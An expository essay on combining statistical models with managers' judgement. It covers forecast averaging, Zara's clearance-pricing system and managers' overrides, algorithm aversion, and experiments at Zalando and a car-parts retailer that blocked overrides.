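Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, using an aluminium retailer's sales records to build an automated copy of each salesperson. The retailer sold thousands of products, often cut to order, and had no price list, so its 17 salespeople set a price for each request. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer fitted a separate regression for each salesperson, using 139,869 past pricing decisions in all. The inputs included the cost of the metal, the weight of the order and how often the client bought. As in the psychologists' studies, they fitted the copies to the prices the salespeople had chosen and ignored whether clients had accepted them.

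The experiment ran for eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes, containing 4,142 separately priced lines. The salesperson first entered a price as usual. For a randomly chosen 58% of quotes, an email then showed the price generated by the salesperson's own copy, and the salesperson could accept that price, keep the original or type in another. For the remaining quotes, the email only let the salesperson confirm or edit the original price, so that both groups got a second look. Profit averaged $105.11 a line with recommendations and $94.16 without, a gain of more than 11%. The gain came from clients accepting more quotes, and the profit on each accepted quote barely changed.

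The salespeople ignored most of the advice. They moved their price towards the recommendation on 19.5% of the lines where they saw it, and on 14.1% of the lines where they did not. Many told the researchers that the tool might help their colleagues but that their own clients were different. They followed it less after a day when clients had accepted many quotes, which may be a sign of overconfidence.

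The 11% gain is hard to interpret because the salespeople seldom took the advice. Among lines whose price the salesperson left alone, clients accepted 51.9% in the group with recommendations and 45.4% in the other group, although a recommendation cannot affect a client's decision if it doesn't change the price. This comparison is imperfect because the recommendations affected which lines were left unchanged, but it suggests that luck may account for part of the gain. A simulation by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer suggests the same. They estimated that charging the copy's price on every quote would raise profit by 4.9%, less than half the gain in the experiment. The salespeople may have taken the advice on just the right quotes, but eight days of data are not enough to establish that.

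In another simulation, a second program sent each quote to the salesperson or the copy, depending on which it predicted would earn more. The estimated gain was 7.8%. The program tended to send the salespeople complicated quotes, such as those with many items or with metal that needed cutting, and the copy routine ones. This division matches Meehl's example of a formula that may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but should be overruled by anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg. The experiment offers only a hint that salespeople noticed exceptional facts of this kind. Clients accepted about 56% of the 101 lines where salespeople moved their price away from the recommendation, against 50% of all lines with recommendations, but more than half of those moves were price cuts, which make any quote easier to accept.

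### The part of a forecast that the data do not explain

Bootstrapping discards the part of a manager's judgement that the recorded facts do not explain. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, asked whether some of that part was worth keeping. They studied five business forecasting tasks, in which buyers predicted catalogue sales of fashion items and brand managers predicted how many shoppers would redeem coupons. In each, they compared the manager's forecasts with those of a simple regression model built from the company's records.

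To illustrate their method for isolating intuition, suppose a catalogue company records each dress's price, the space it gets on the page and the past sales of similar dresses.

1. A regression of actual sales on these variables gives the model's forecast for a new dress, say 900.
2. A regression of the buyer's past forecasts on the same variables gives the forecast that this buyer would usually make for such a dress, say 1,000.
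3. The buyer actually forecasts 1,300. The 300 that the variables do not explain is what Blattberg and Hoch call intuition.
4. Repeating this for many dresses shows whether sales tend to beat the model's forecast when the buyer's intuition is positive and fall short of it when the intuition is negative.

The extra 300 might reflect a colour the buyer has seen everywhere in Milan, or just the buyer's good mood. Dawes explains bootstrapping by assuming that the whole difference is noise, and Blattberg and Hoch test that assumption in their fourth step.

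In all five situations, the combination of model and manager outperformed either alone. The combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better single source, a 16% improvement. These figures imply that the better source explained roughly 56% of the variation and the combination 65%. Blattberg and Hoch cross-validated the analyses by testing the combinations on cases they had not used to fit them, so the gain isn't simply the result of adding another variable.

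Even weak intuition can produce such a gain. Because intuition is uncorrelated with the model's inputs, any variation in sales it explains adds directly to the model's R². When the model is the better source, a gain of 0.09 requires a correlation of only 0.3 between intuition and sales. A manager with intuition this weak would be a poor replacement for the model but can still improve its forecasts.

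R² does not detect consistent bias. It measures how closely forecasts rise and fall with sales, and a regression can correct their general level afterwards. A buyer whose forecasts are always 30% too high can therefore have the same R² as one who is right on average, but a company that ordered from the first buyer's forecasts would have many unsold dresses. A firm that wants to use its managers' forecasts directly has to check them for bias too.

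Blattberg and Hoch also assessed giving the model's and the manager's forecasts equal weight, which avoids having to estimate weights. Their subtitle describes this rule as 50% model and 50% manager. For the dress, it gives a forecast of 1,100, the average of 900 and 1,300.

*Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* splits an expert's forecast into a rule and unobserved intuition, much as Blattberg and Hoch did, and suggests that the average may improve because of the rule rather than the intuition. An illustration with 1,221 cases of product sales supports this where the rule dominates the intuition. In the dress example, the company could average the model's 900 with the 1,000 the buyer would usually forecast and get 950 without asking the buyer. Blattberg and Hoch's results suggest that leaving out the buyer's intuition would lose some accuracy, but the effect may well differ between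 firms. A firm with good records can find out by testing the average with and without the buyer's intuition.

### When an average beats the better forecast

Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. If the model forecasts 40, the manager forecasts 60 and sales turn out to be 50, each is wrong by 10 and their average is exactly right. If both are too high, their average is too high as well. The important quantity is therefore the correlation between their errors, r. Let s₁ be the standard error of the model's forecast and s₂ that of the manager's. If neither is biased, the variance of the error of a 50/50 average is

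(s₁² + s₂² + 2rs₁s₂)/4

Suppose a firm averages a model's forecast, which has a standard error of 10 units, with a manager's, which has a standard error of 12. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the variance of the average is (100 + 144 + 48)/4 = 73 and its standard error is about 8.5, so the average is more accurate than the model even though the manager is less accurate. If the correlation is 0.9, the variance is (100 + 144 + 216)/4 = 115 and the standard error is about 10.7, so the firm would do better to use the model alone. Averaging improves on the model only when the correlation is below 0.65.

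The firm does not have to weight the two equally. The weight on the manager that minimises the variance is

(s₁² − rs₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

with a floor of zero.

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of a 50/50 average | Best weight on the manager | Standard error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 41% | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 39% | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 32% | 9.3 |
| 0.65 | 10.0 | 25% | 9.7 |
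| 0.9 | 10.7 | 0% | 10.0 |

When the correlation between the model's and the manager's errors is low, equal weights are almost as good as the best ones, for much the same reason that they did so well in Dawes's data. They are a mistake when the manager mostly repeats the model's errors or is much less accurate than the model. For example, if the model's standard error is 10 and the manager's is above about 17, a 50/50 average is less accurate than the model alone, even when their errors are uncorrelated.

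A firm that has kept both sets of forecasts can calculate the correlation between their past errors. Guessing the correlation would be unwise. De Langhe's *The Manager as an Intuitive Statistician* reviews nearly a century of research that found people have poor intuitions about variance and correlation.

Armstrong (2001) writes in *Combining Forecasts* that the errors of two forecasts are almost always positively correlated in practice. Even so, in 30 comparisons that Armstrong collected, equal-weight averages reduced error by 12.5% on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. These reductions are relative to the typical individual forecast, which is easier to beat than the better single source that Blattberg and Hoch used as their benchmark. One of the 30 comparisons covered attendance at 15 performing-arts events. A model was off by 31.2% on average, and the events' managers, who had seen its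 forecasts, were off by 34.8%. The simple average of the two was off by 28.9%, an error 12% lower than the typical forecast's and 7% lower than the model's, though 15 events is a small sample.

Combining forecasts reduces error most when they come from different kinds of sources. Armstrong cites a study of company earnings in which averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts reduced the error by 0.6% and averaging two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%. Averaging an analysts' forecast with a statistical extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%. He also recommends using a fixed rule to combine forecasts. In an experiment with 35 people, combining two forecasts by judgement took longer and was less accurate than using a mechanical rule.

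Hoch and Schkade (1996), in *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems*, proposed building decision support systems around what managers do well and using technology to make up for their weaknesses. Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products*, tested what information to show forecasters, using music-industry forecasts of where new pop singles would enter the Top 100 chart. When the firm relied on people alone, it did best to give them both historical data and contextual information, which can include promotional activity. When it planned to combine their forecasts with a statistical model, it did better to give them only the contextual information.

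The model already uses the sales history, so a manager who studies it too is likely to spend effort reproducing what the model does better. A manager who doesn't see the history has to think about what is unusual in this case. This makes the manager's own forecast less accurate but improves the combined forecast. Many managers would find this hard to accept, especially if the firm judged them on the accuracy of their own forecasts.

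### Which changes to a forecast help

In most companies, a planner adjusts the software's forecast instead of averaging it with their own. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues took as a sign of optimism. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite a 2005 study by Nikolopoulos and colleagues that also found that large adjustments helped and small ones did not.

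A planner can be right about the direction of an adjustment and still make the forecast worse. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and the planner raises this to 160 because of a promotion. The change helps only if sales exceed 130, the midpoint. If the promotion lifts sales to 120, the planner was right to expect an increase, but the error has grown from 20 to 40. Averaging the two forecasts gives 130 and an error of 10. The 50/50 rule halves every adjustment, which protects a firm against planners who overreact to real news.

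If a planner changes a forecast from 100 to 102, the change can reduce the error by two units at most. Ordinary variation in sales is usually much larger, so the planner will rarely learn from the result whether the change helped. A planner can also make a small adjustment for no particular reason, simply feeling that 100 looks slightly low, but will make a large one after hearing that a retailer has cancelled an order. The size of an adjustment is therefore probably a rough sign that the planner has private information. Its direction probably is too, since a planner who hopes for high sales is likely to need real evidence before cutting a forecast.

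The sensible policy is therefore to discourage small adjustments and to ask planners for a reason when they want to raise a forecast. Setting only a minimum size would be a mistake, because planners could exaggerate their adjustments to meet it. The evidence also comes from adjustments that planners chose to make, so it does not prove what would happen if a firm blocked some of them. Zalando and an auto-parts retailer have since run experiments that selectively blocked managers' overrides.

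### People working with AI

More recent research on AI advice has been less encouraging about combinations. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions. Results were significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as text, though far fewer experiments covered these. Combinations tended to beat both people and AI when the people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

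This seems to contradict Blattberg and Hoch, who found a gain in every situation they studied. But they used a formula to combine the model's forecasts with the managers', whereas in most of the AI experiments a person saw the AI's answer and then decided whether to use it. That person had to judge when the AI was wrong, which is difficult for someone who is worse at the task than the AI. Blattberg and Hoch's managers also knew their markets, while participants in an experiment often have only the information on the screen, which the AI has too. The two findings are compatible if a gain requires both information the model lacks and a sound way of using it.

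Newer trials with language models fit this explanation. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone. The trial repeats Meehl's comparison with a language model in place of the formula. The doctors had only the written cases, so they could not notice anything the descriptions left out.

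*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean et al., 2026) found a much larger loss. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to identify what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without them. The participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about experienced managers, but it shows how much of a good model's accuracy can be lost when a person makes the decision with its help.

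Both trials used models that have long since been surpassed. Better models change how the two forecasts should be weighted, even if managers are as good as ever. Suppose the model's standard error falls from 10 to 6, while the manager's stays at 12 and the correlation between their errors stays at 0.2. A 50/50 average then has a standard error of 7.2, which is worse than the model alone. The manager is still worth consulting, because giving the manager's forecast a weight of 14% reduces the standard error to 5.7. If the model also gains access to much of what the manager knows, through sources such as sales calls or customers' emails, their errors are likely to become more correlated. If the correlation reaches 0.5, the best weight on the manager's forecast is zero.

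## Zara: managers who ignored a pricing system's advice

Even when a firm knows how much weight to give its managers' judgement, it still has to persuade them to leave the rest to the model. Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, struggled to do this. In a trial, its pricing system raised revenue from clearance sales by an estimated 6%. But during the worldwide rollout in winter 2010, managers overrode 39% of the system's prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 54% in countries where the stores were franchised.

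### One manager, hundreds of prices

Zara clears its unsold clothes twice a year, in sales that last two to three months. One person in each country, the country manager, sets the prices with help from a small pricing committee and usually revises them every week. At the start of the winter 2010 sales, that meant setting more than 200 prices for women's clothes alone.

Managers do not price garments one by one. Zara sorts clothes into groups, such as women's basic skirts, and divides each group into clusters of garments that had the same price during the season. Shop staff have to find each garment and put a new sticker on it, so the company's rules keep pricing simple:

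- The price of a cluster can fall but never rise.
- All garments in a cluster must have the same price.
- A cluster that cost more than another during the season can never become the cheaper of the two.
- Once two clusters have the same price, they form one category and stay together until the sales end.

If a manager cuts the €19.95 tops to €14.95 and leaves the €14.95 tops unchanged, they can never price the two clusters separately again.

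Before the system arrived, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. It listed each category's run-out time, which is the remaining stock divided by the current rate of sale. If a category would not run out before the end of the sales, they usually cut its price. Otherwise they left the price alone. They also cut prices to merge categories, which left them fewer prices to set the following week. Most aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

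### How the system chooses a price

Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe the system they developed with Zara. It first forecasts demand for each garment from the number of units Zara bought, the garment's age, its recent sales, its price and whether enough stock remains for a decent display. If everything else stays the same, demand is proportional to

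(current price / regular price)^β

where β is the price elasticity, a negative number. If β is −1.2, a 25% price cut raises demand by about 41%. Zara rarely discounts during the season, so at the start of the sales it has almost no evidence of how customers will respond to cheaper prices for this year's clothes. The system therefore starts with elasticities from earlier years. From the third week, it gives 85% of the weight to the latest week's estimate.

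An optimiser then looks for the prices within Zara's rules that would bring in the most revenue over the remaining weeks, including what wholesalers would pay for unsold stock. It treats the forecast as certain, which makes the problem small enough to solve in minutes. Zara applies only the current week's prices and runs the program again with new data a week later.

Suppose a category has 1,000 units left and four weeks to go. It sells 200 units a week at €20 and would sell 280 at €15, and wholesalers pay €1 for each leftover unit.

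| When the price falls to €15 | Sold at €20 | Sold at €15 | Left over | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | €15,000 |
| After one week | 200 | 800 | 0 | €16,000 |
| After two weeks | 400 | 560 | 40 | €16,440 |
| After three weeks | 600 | 280 | 120 | €16,320 |
| Never | 800 | 0 | 200 | €16,200 |

The run-out time is five weeks, so under the old rule the manager would cut the price now, which is the worst of the five choices. The best plan is to wait two weeks and accept some leftovers. The system would therefore recommend no change this week, and a manager watching the run-out time might well think that was a mistake.

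### The trial in Belgium and Ireland

Caro and Gallien tested the system from January to March 2009, during the clearance sales for the autumn-winter 2008 season. In Belgium, the model suggested prices for twelve groups of more classic women's clothes, while managers priced eight groups aimed at younger women in the old way. In Ireland, the arrangement was reversed. In seven other western European countries, managers priced all twenty groups in the old way.

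The measure of success was Y, the revenue from the sales divided by the value of the starting stock at regular prices. Across the seven comparison countries, Y was 2.2 percentage points lower for the classic groups than for the younger ones. In Belgium, where the model priced the classic groups, their Y was 0.5 points higher, which suggests that the model added 2.7 points. In Ireland, where the model priced the younger groups, Y for the classic groups was 4.8 points lower, which suggests a gain of 2.6 points.

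Caro and Gallien left one Irish group out of their main estimate because its managers had stopped following the model after a forecast overestimated sales by 35%. Without this group, the Irish gain rises to 3.1 points and the average gain to 2.9. Since Y is usually about 50%, the average gain amounts to a 5.8% increase in revenue. Excluding managers who had lost confidence in the system makes it look slightly better than it was. With the group included, the increase is about 5.3%.

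The Irish result has a bigger weakness. When Caro and Gallien repeated the calculation for 2007, when no model was in use, they found a difference of 2.3 points in the same direction, almost as large as the supposed effect. In Belgium, the 2007 difference was 1.7 points in the opposite direction. Subtracting the 2007 figures would leave a gain of 4.4 points in Belgium and only 0.3 in Ireland. The average would still be a revenue gain of almost 5%, but nearly all of it would come from one small country.

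The trial also tested the model only together with human review. The pricing committee and country managers discussed the model's prices and could reject them, although they seldom did outside that one Irish group.

### What managers did after the rollout

Zara gradually extended the system to other countries until 2012. Managers of countries with Zara's own stores had to use it but could override any price, while franchises could ignore it. The managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations willingly.

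Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined 374,366 pricing decisions from seven clearance campaigns between winter 2010 and winter 2013. They counted a manager as following a recommendation only if the final price matched it exactly, so choosing the next price down counted as a deviation just as much as halving the price.

To find out why managers overrode the system's advice, they used the winter 2010 data to estimate how a category's run-out time and the number of categories in its group affected whether a manager deviated from the advice and by how much.

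| Winter 2010 | Own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra week of run-out time | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Change in the chance of an override for each extra category | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |

Slow-selling stock also led to larger deviations. Each extra week of run-out time made deviations about 11% larger in own-store countries and 5% larger in franchises. An extra category made them 23% larger in own-store countries but had no clear effect on their size in franchises.

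Managers seem to have been following the old rule here. The system's median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. When managers overrode the system, they also tended to leave one category fewer than it recommended. But slow stock has only a modest effect. Ten extra weeks of run-out time would raise the own-store override rate from 39% to about 48%, so slow stock doesn't explain most overrides.

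The opposite responses to extra categories are harder to interpret. Own-store managers seem to have simplified their work by merging prices, while franchise managers left more of it to the system. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the own-store managers, who all made their decisions at headquarters in Spain, may have felt they needed to prove themselves to their colleagues. This explanation is a guess, and the franchise effect is only weakly significant.

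### Two changes to the screen

The designers had modelled the system's screen on the old weekly reports, so it still emphasised stock and run-out times. In summer 2011 Zara added Y, the measure the optimiser maximised, but this had no significant effect on adherence. A year later, it added the manager's own Y for the same group and week of the previous year, which let managers judge whether the current Y was good. After this change, franchise adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points from its original 46.4%.

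That figure comes from a difference-in-differences comparison. Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared the change in franchise adherence with the change in own-store adherence. If franchise adherence had risen by 12 points and own-store adherence by 2.5, the estimated effect would be 9.5 points. The method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if the screen had not changed.

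Own-store managers are an imperfect comparison group because they also saw the new figures and had helped to design the changes. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, they were already taking Y into account before it appeared on the screen. The estimate is too low if the changes also raised these managers' adherence, and too high if franchises, which started well behind, were catching up anyway, although the analysis does allow for how long each country had used the system.

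The effect was largest, at 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had adhered least, while adherence fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had adhered most. Some of this difference is probably chance, because people with extreme scores in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. The two researchers call their results on the screen changes preliminary.

### Restrictiveness and guidance

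Two decades earlier, Mark Silver, an information systems researcher, had described the choices that Zara's designers faced. Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, pointed out that a decision support system limits a manager to some of the possible ways to reach a decision, although people usually think of it as adding to what a manager can do. He called this restrictiveness and proposed that designers set it deliberately. Designers can also use what he called decisional guidance, which is the way a system steers users within those limits. Silver (1990) related both to a disagreement over whether designers should push users towards a particular way of deciding or let them find their own.

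Zara's pricing rules were restrictive, since managers could not raise a price or split a category. But the system hardly restricted how they used its advice, because they could replace any recommended price with another that the rules allowed. When Zara changed the screen, it kept this freedom and altered only the guidance.

Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, recognised that guidance can also be accidental. Zara's designers copied the old reports, which steered managers towards clearing stock, while the recommended prices steered them towards revenue. *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance* distinguishes suggestive guidance, which recommends an action, from informative guidance, which gives users relevant facts and lets them draw their own conclusions. Zara's recommended prices were suggestive, and last year's Y was informative. Informative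 guidance may have worked here because it gave managers a reason to care about the goal behind the recommendations.

Zara could have restricted overrides instead, for example by letting managers move only one step up or down its list of permitted prices. Experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that people would accept such a limit.

### Aversion to algorithms or attachment to a rule?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants, mostly students or online workers. The task was to predict how well MBA students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, which in most of the experiments meant their own. Before choosing, they saw the model's results, a person's, both or neither.

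The model predicted better than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and almost twice as large for the states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen a person's results. Of those who saw both, 83% had seen the model do better. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the person in only one. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly.

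In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered in another experiment, where 71% chose the model with a limit of 10 percentiles and 68% with a limit of two. In a further experiment, people who chose limited adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited adjustment.

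However, people do not always distrust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. In the 2015 experiments, most people were willing to rely on the model before they saw it make a mistake.

One episode at Zara closely matches the aversion experiments. During the trial, Irish managers lost confidence in the model's prices for one group after a bad forecast and kept rejecting them in the following weeks. Attachment to the old rule better explains what managers did during the rollout. Distrust of the system could explain why they changed its prices, but not the direction of the changes. Managers following the old rule would set lower prices for slow stock and use fewer categories, as the data show. The rule can even explain some of the higher prices, since they would leave a price alone if the stock was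 due to run out in time. The second screen change also raised adherence without making the forecasts more accurate.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not test whether managers overrode the system more often after bad forecasts, so some managers may have gone back to the old rule because they had seen the new system fail.

### When more adherence is worth having

Following the model more often raises revenue only if its prices are better than the managers' in the cases where managers would otherwise override it. The trial's gain of about 6% is an average over all the prices in the trial, and managers do not choose their overrides at random, so the gain does not show that the model's prices are better in those cases.

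Suppose a manager overrides 40 of 100 recommended prices. Thirty of the overrides lose €100 each, and ten, based on private information, gain €400 each. The 40 overrides together earn €1,000 even though three-quarters of them are mistakes, and forcing the manager to accept every recommendation would lose that money. A better screen that prevented ten of the mistakes would raise both adherence and revenue. A screen that discouraged ten overrides at random would raise adherence by the same amount but lose €250 on average.

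Zara's managers could have had good reasons for some of their overrides. The model leaves out competitors' prices and doesn't account for customers buying one garment instead of another. It also doesn't directly include the cost of shop space, although clearance stock takes up room that the new collection could use. Caro and Gallien knew this, but the cost was hard to estimate, so the optimiser accounts for it only by reducing the number of different prices as the sales go on. A manager who cleared the racks early may have sold more new clothes, and Y does not count those sales.

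A tight limit on overrides would have been risky for the same reason. Such a limit suits the forecasting experiments, in which participants knew nothing that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that it may not improve accuracy when people have important information of their own. Among the supply-chain planners that Fildes and colleagues studied, large adjustments helped most.

The revenue data do not establish whether overriding the system's advice reduced revenue. Adherence and Y were both higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but much else could have changed in those three years. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue. Overrides may have reduced revenue, but slow-selling stock would produce the same pattern, because it reduces revenue and makes managers more likely to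 override.

When a manager rejected the recommended price for a category, Zara saw only the revenue from the price the manager chose. To compare the two prices, Zara would have had to enforce the recommended one in a random sample of the cases where managers wanted to override it, much as Zalando and an auto-parts retailer later did.

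## Zalando and an auto-parts retailer: experiments that blocked managers' overrides

Unlike Zara, two retailers have blocked some of their managers' overrides at random to measure the overrides' value. An American car-parts chain found that its buyers' overrides lost money on most products but made money on new ones. Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, found that it could partly predict which overrides would be profitable.

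### Vetoes at a car-parts retailer

Kesavan and Kushwaha report the car-parts trial in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). The chain's buyers, known as merchants, decide which parts its stores carry. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which don't fit other models, and drivers who need one rarely wait for a back order. The retailer built a tool that forecasts each part's demand at each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flags slow sellers for removal. Merchants could veto removals and vetoed more than half, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

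A veto is profitable only if the part sells often enough to cover the cost of keeping it, which the retailer put at 25% of the purchase price a year. If the retailer buys a part for $40 and sells it for $60, keeping one in stock costs $10 a year and each sale earns $20, so the store has to sell at least one every two years. With sales this slow, a small error in the forecast can lead to the wrong decision.

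For each product in the main analysis, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Because the trial compared the same product under both rules, differences between products could not explain the result. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, but the main analysis uses only the 4,397 that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores.

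The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised profit by more than 23% for products in their growth stage. Merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the parts. The evidence is stronger for the gain on growth-stage products, which is significant at the 1% level in all of Kesavan and Kushwaha's robustness checks, than for the overall loss, which is significant only at the 10% level in most of them.

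New parts have little sales history for a tool to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer, who buys parts directly from the manufacturer, so suppliers know which parts are failing long before an independent retailer does. Merchants said in interviews that they often exchanged such information with suppliers. These exchanges probably explain the merchants' success with new parts, but the trial did not compare merchants who had them with merchants who did not.

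### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment at a US spare-parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast, but an algorithm still made the stocking decision. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that the merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the forecast alone.

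The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins produced 66% of the net gain. The top three tenths produced slightly more than the entire net gain, because adjustments reduced profit in three of the lower tenths. Merchants cut the mean squared error of forecasts for new products from 5.98 to 2.35, but the error barely changed for established products as a whole.

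The appendix also sets out how good a merchant's information has to be. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

A merchant's adjustments add variance of their own, var(η). To offset it, the merchant has to adjust down when the algorithm is too high and up when it is too low, which makes the covariance negative. The total variance falls only if the covariance is below −var(η)/2. In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the adjustments reduced the total variance by 1,768. A merchant with real but weaker information could have made the forecasts worse.

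In the first trial, merchants could only decide whether to keep a part that the tool had recommended removing. In the second, they could adjust a forecast up or down, and the algorithm then weighed the new figure against the costs of holding stock. This may be why their judgement helped more in the second trial, though the two experiments also covered different products.

### How Zalando sets prices

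Unlike Zara's system, which recommended prices, Zalando's algorithm sets them by default. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, then chooses discounts between 0% and 70% to maximise profit subject to a revenue target and the available stock. The system also limits the size of a discount and how far a price can move in a week, so that an unreliable forecast cannot cause a drastic change.

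Category managers see these prices and can propose a deeper discount, but not a higher price. Each specialises in part of the assortment, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and knows about trends that are hard to record as data. But they propose the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm can vary it by country.

Pricing managers then approve or reject their country's proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount level fits the country's business constraints, so every override is formally approved without a second person assessing the individual price.

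*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

To limit the commercial risk, the first experiment covered only overrides that Zalando expected to do badly. For each one, the company's existing tools predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The researchers ranked the overrides by the difference and kept the worse half, which left 32,897 products in 12 countries.

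They then blocked the overrides for some of these products for 15 days. They randomised groups of similar products instead of single ones, because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their proposals in response.

The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, including products that nobody wanted to override. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table gives the effects of blocking, so a fall in profit means the overrides had been raising profit.

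| Products | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides in the worse half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: whole assortment | −0.3% | −3.7% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: all products with overrides | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Of these, worse half by predicted quality | +14% | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
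| Of these, better half by predicted quality | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% applies only to the products with blocked overrides, not to Zalando's overall profit, and it is relative to the profit or loss those products would have made at the managers' prices. Huelden and colleagues note that this baseline was positive for one half of the sample and negative for the other. When profits and losses offset each other, the baseline can be close to zero, so even a small change can be a large percentage.

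The strongest evidence that managers add value comes from the second experiment, where blocking the better half of their overrides cut profit by about a third, a statistically significant result. The evidence against the worse half is less consistent. Zalando had blocked the same kind of overrides in the first experiment, but the estimated gain fell from 237% to 10.5% in the second and was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but that does not explain why the estimate itself was so much lower. Part of the reason may be that the managers' discounts were smaller this time, since blocking them raised prices by only 14%.

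Both experiments were also too short to follow the unsold stock. In the first, blocking overrides reduced sales by 65%, which left Zalando with many unsold clothes that it might have had to discount more heavily later in the season. A category manager who cuts prices early to avoid those later discounts will look worse over two weeks than over a whole season.

### A filter for overrides

Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block some overrides and accept the rest. For each proposed override, it can compare the predicted margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price, then block the overrides that rank too low on this comparison, all without a new forecasting system.

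Suppose 10% of proposed overrides gain €30 each and the other 90% lose €5 each. A filter stops two-thirds of the bad ones but also, by mistake, a fifth of the good ones. For 1,000 proposals, the results are:

| Rule | Good overrides allowed | Bad overrides allowed | Total | Per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 100 | 900 | −€1,500 | −€1.50 |
| Block all | 0 | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| Use the filter | 80 | 300 | €900 | €0.90 |

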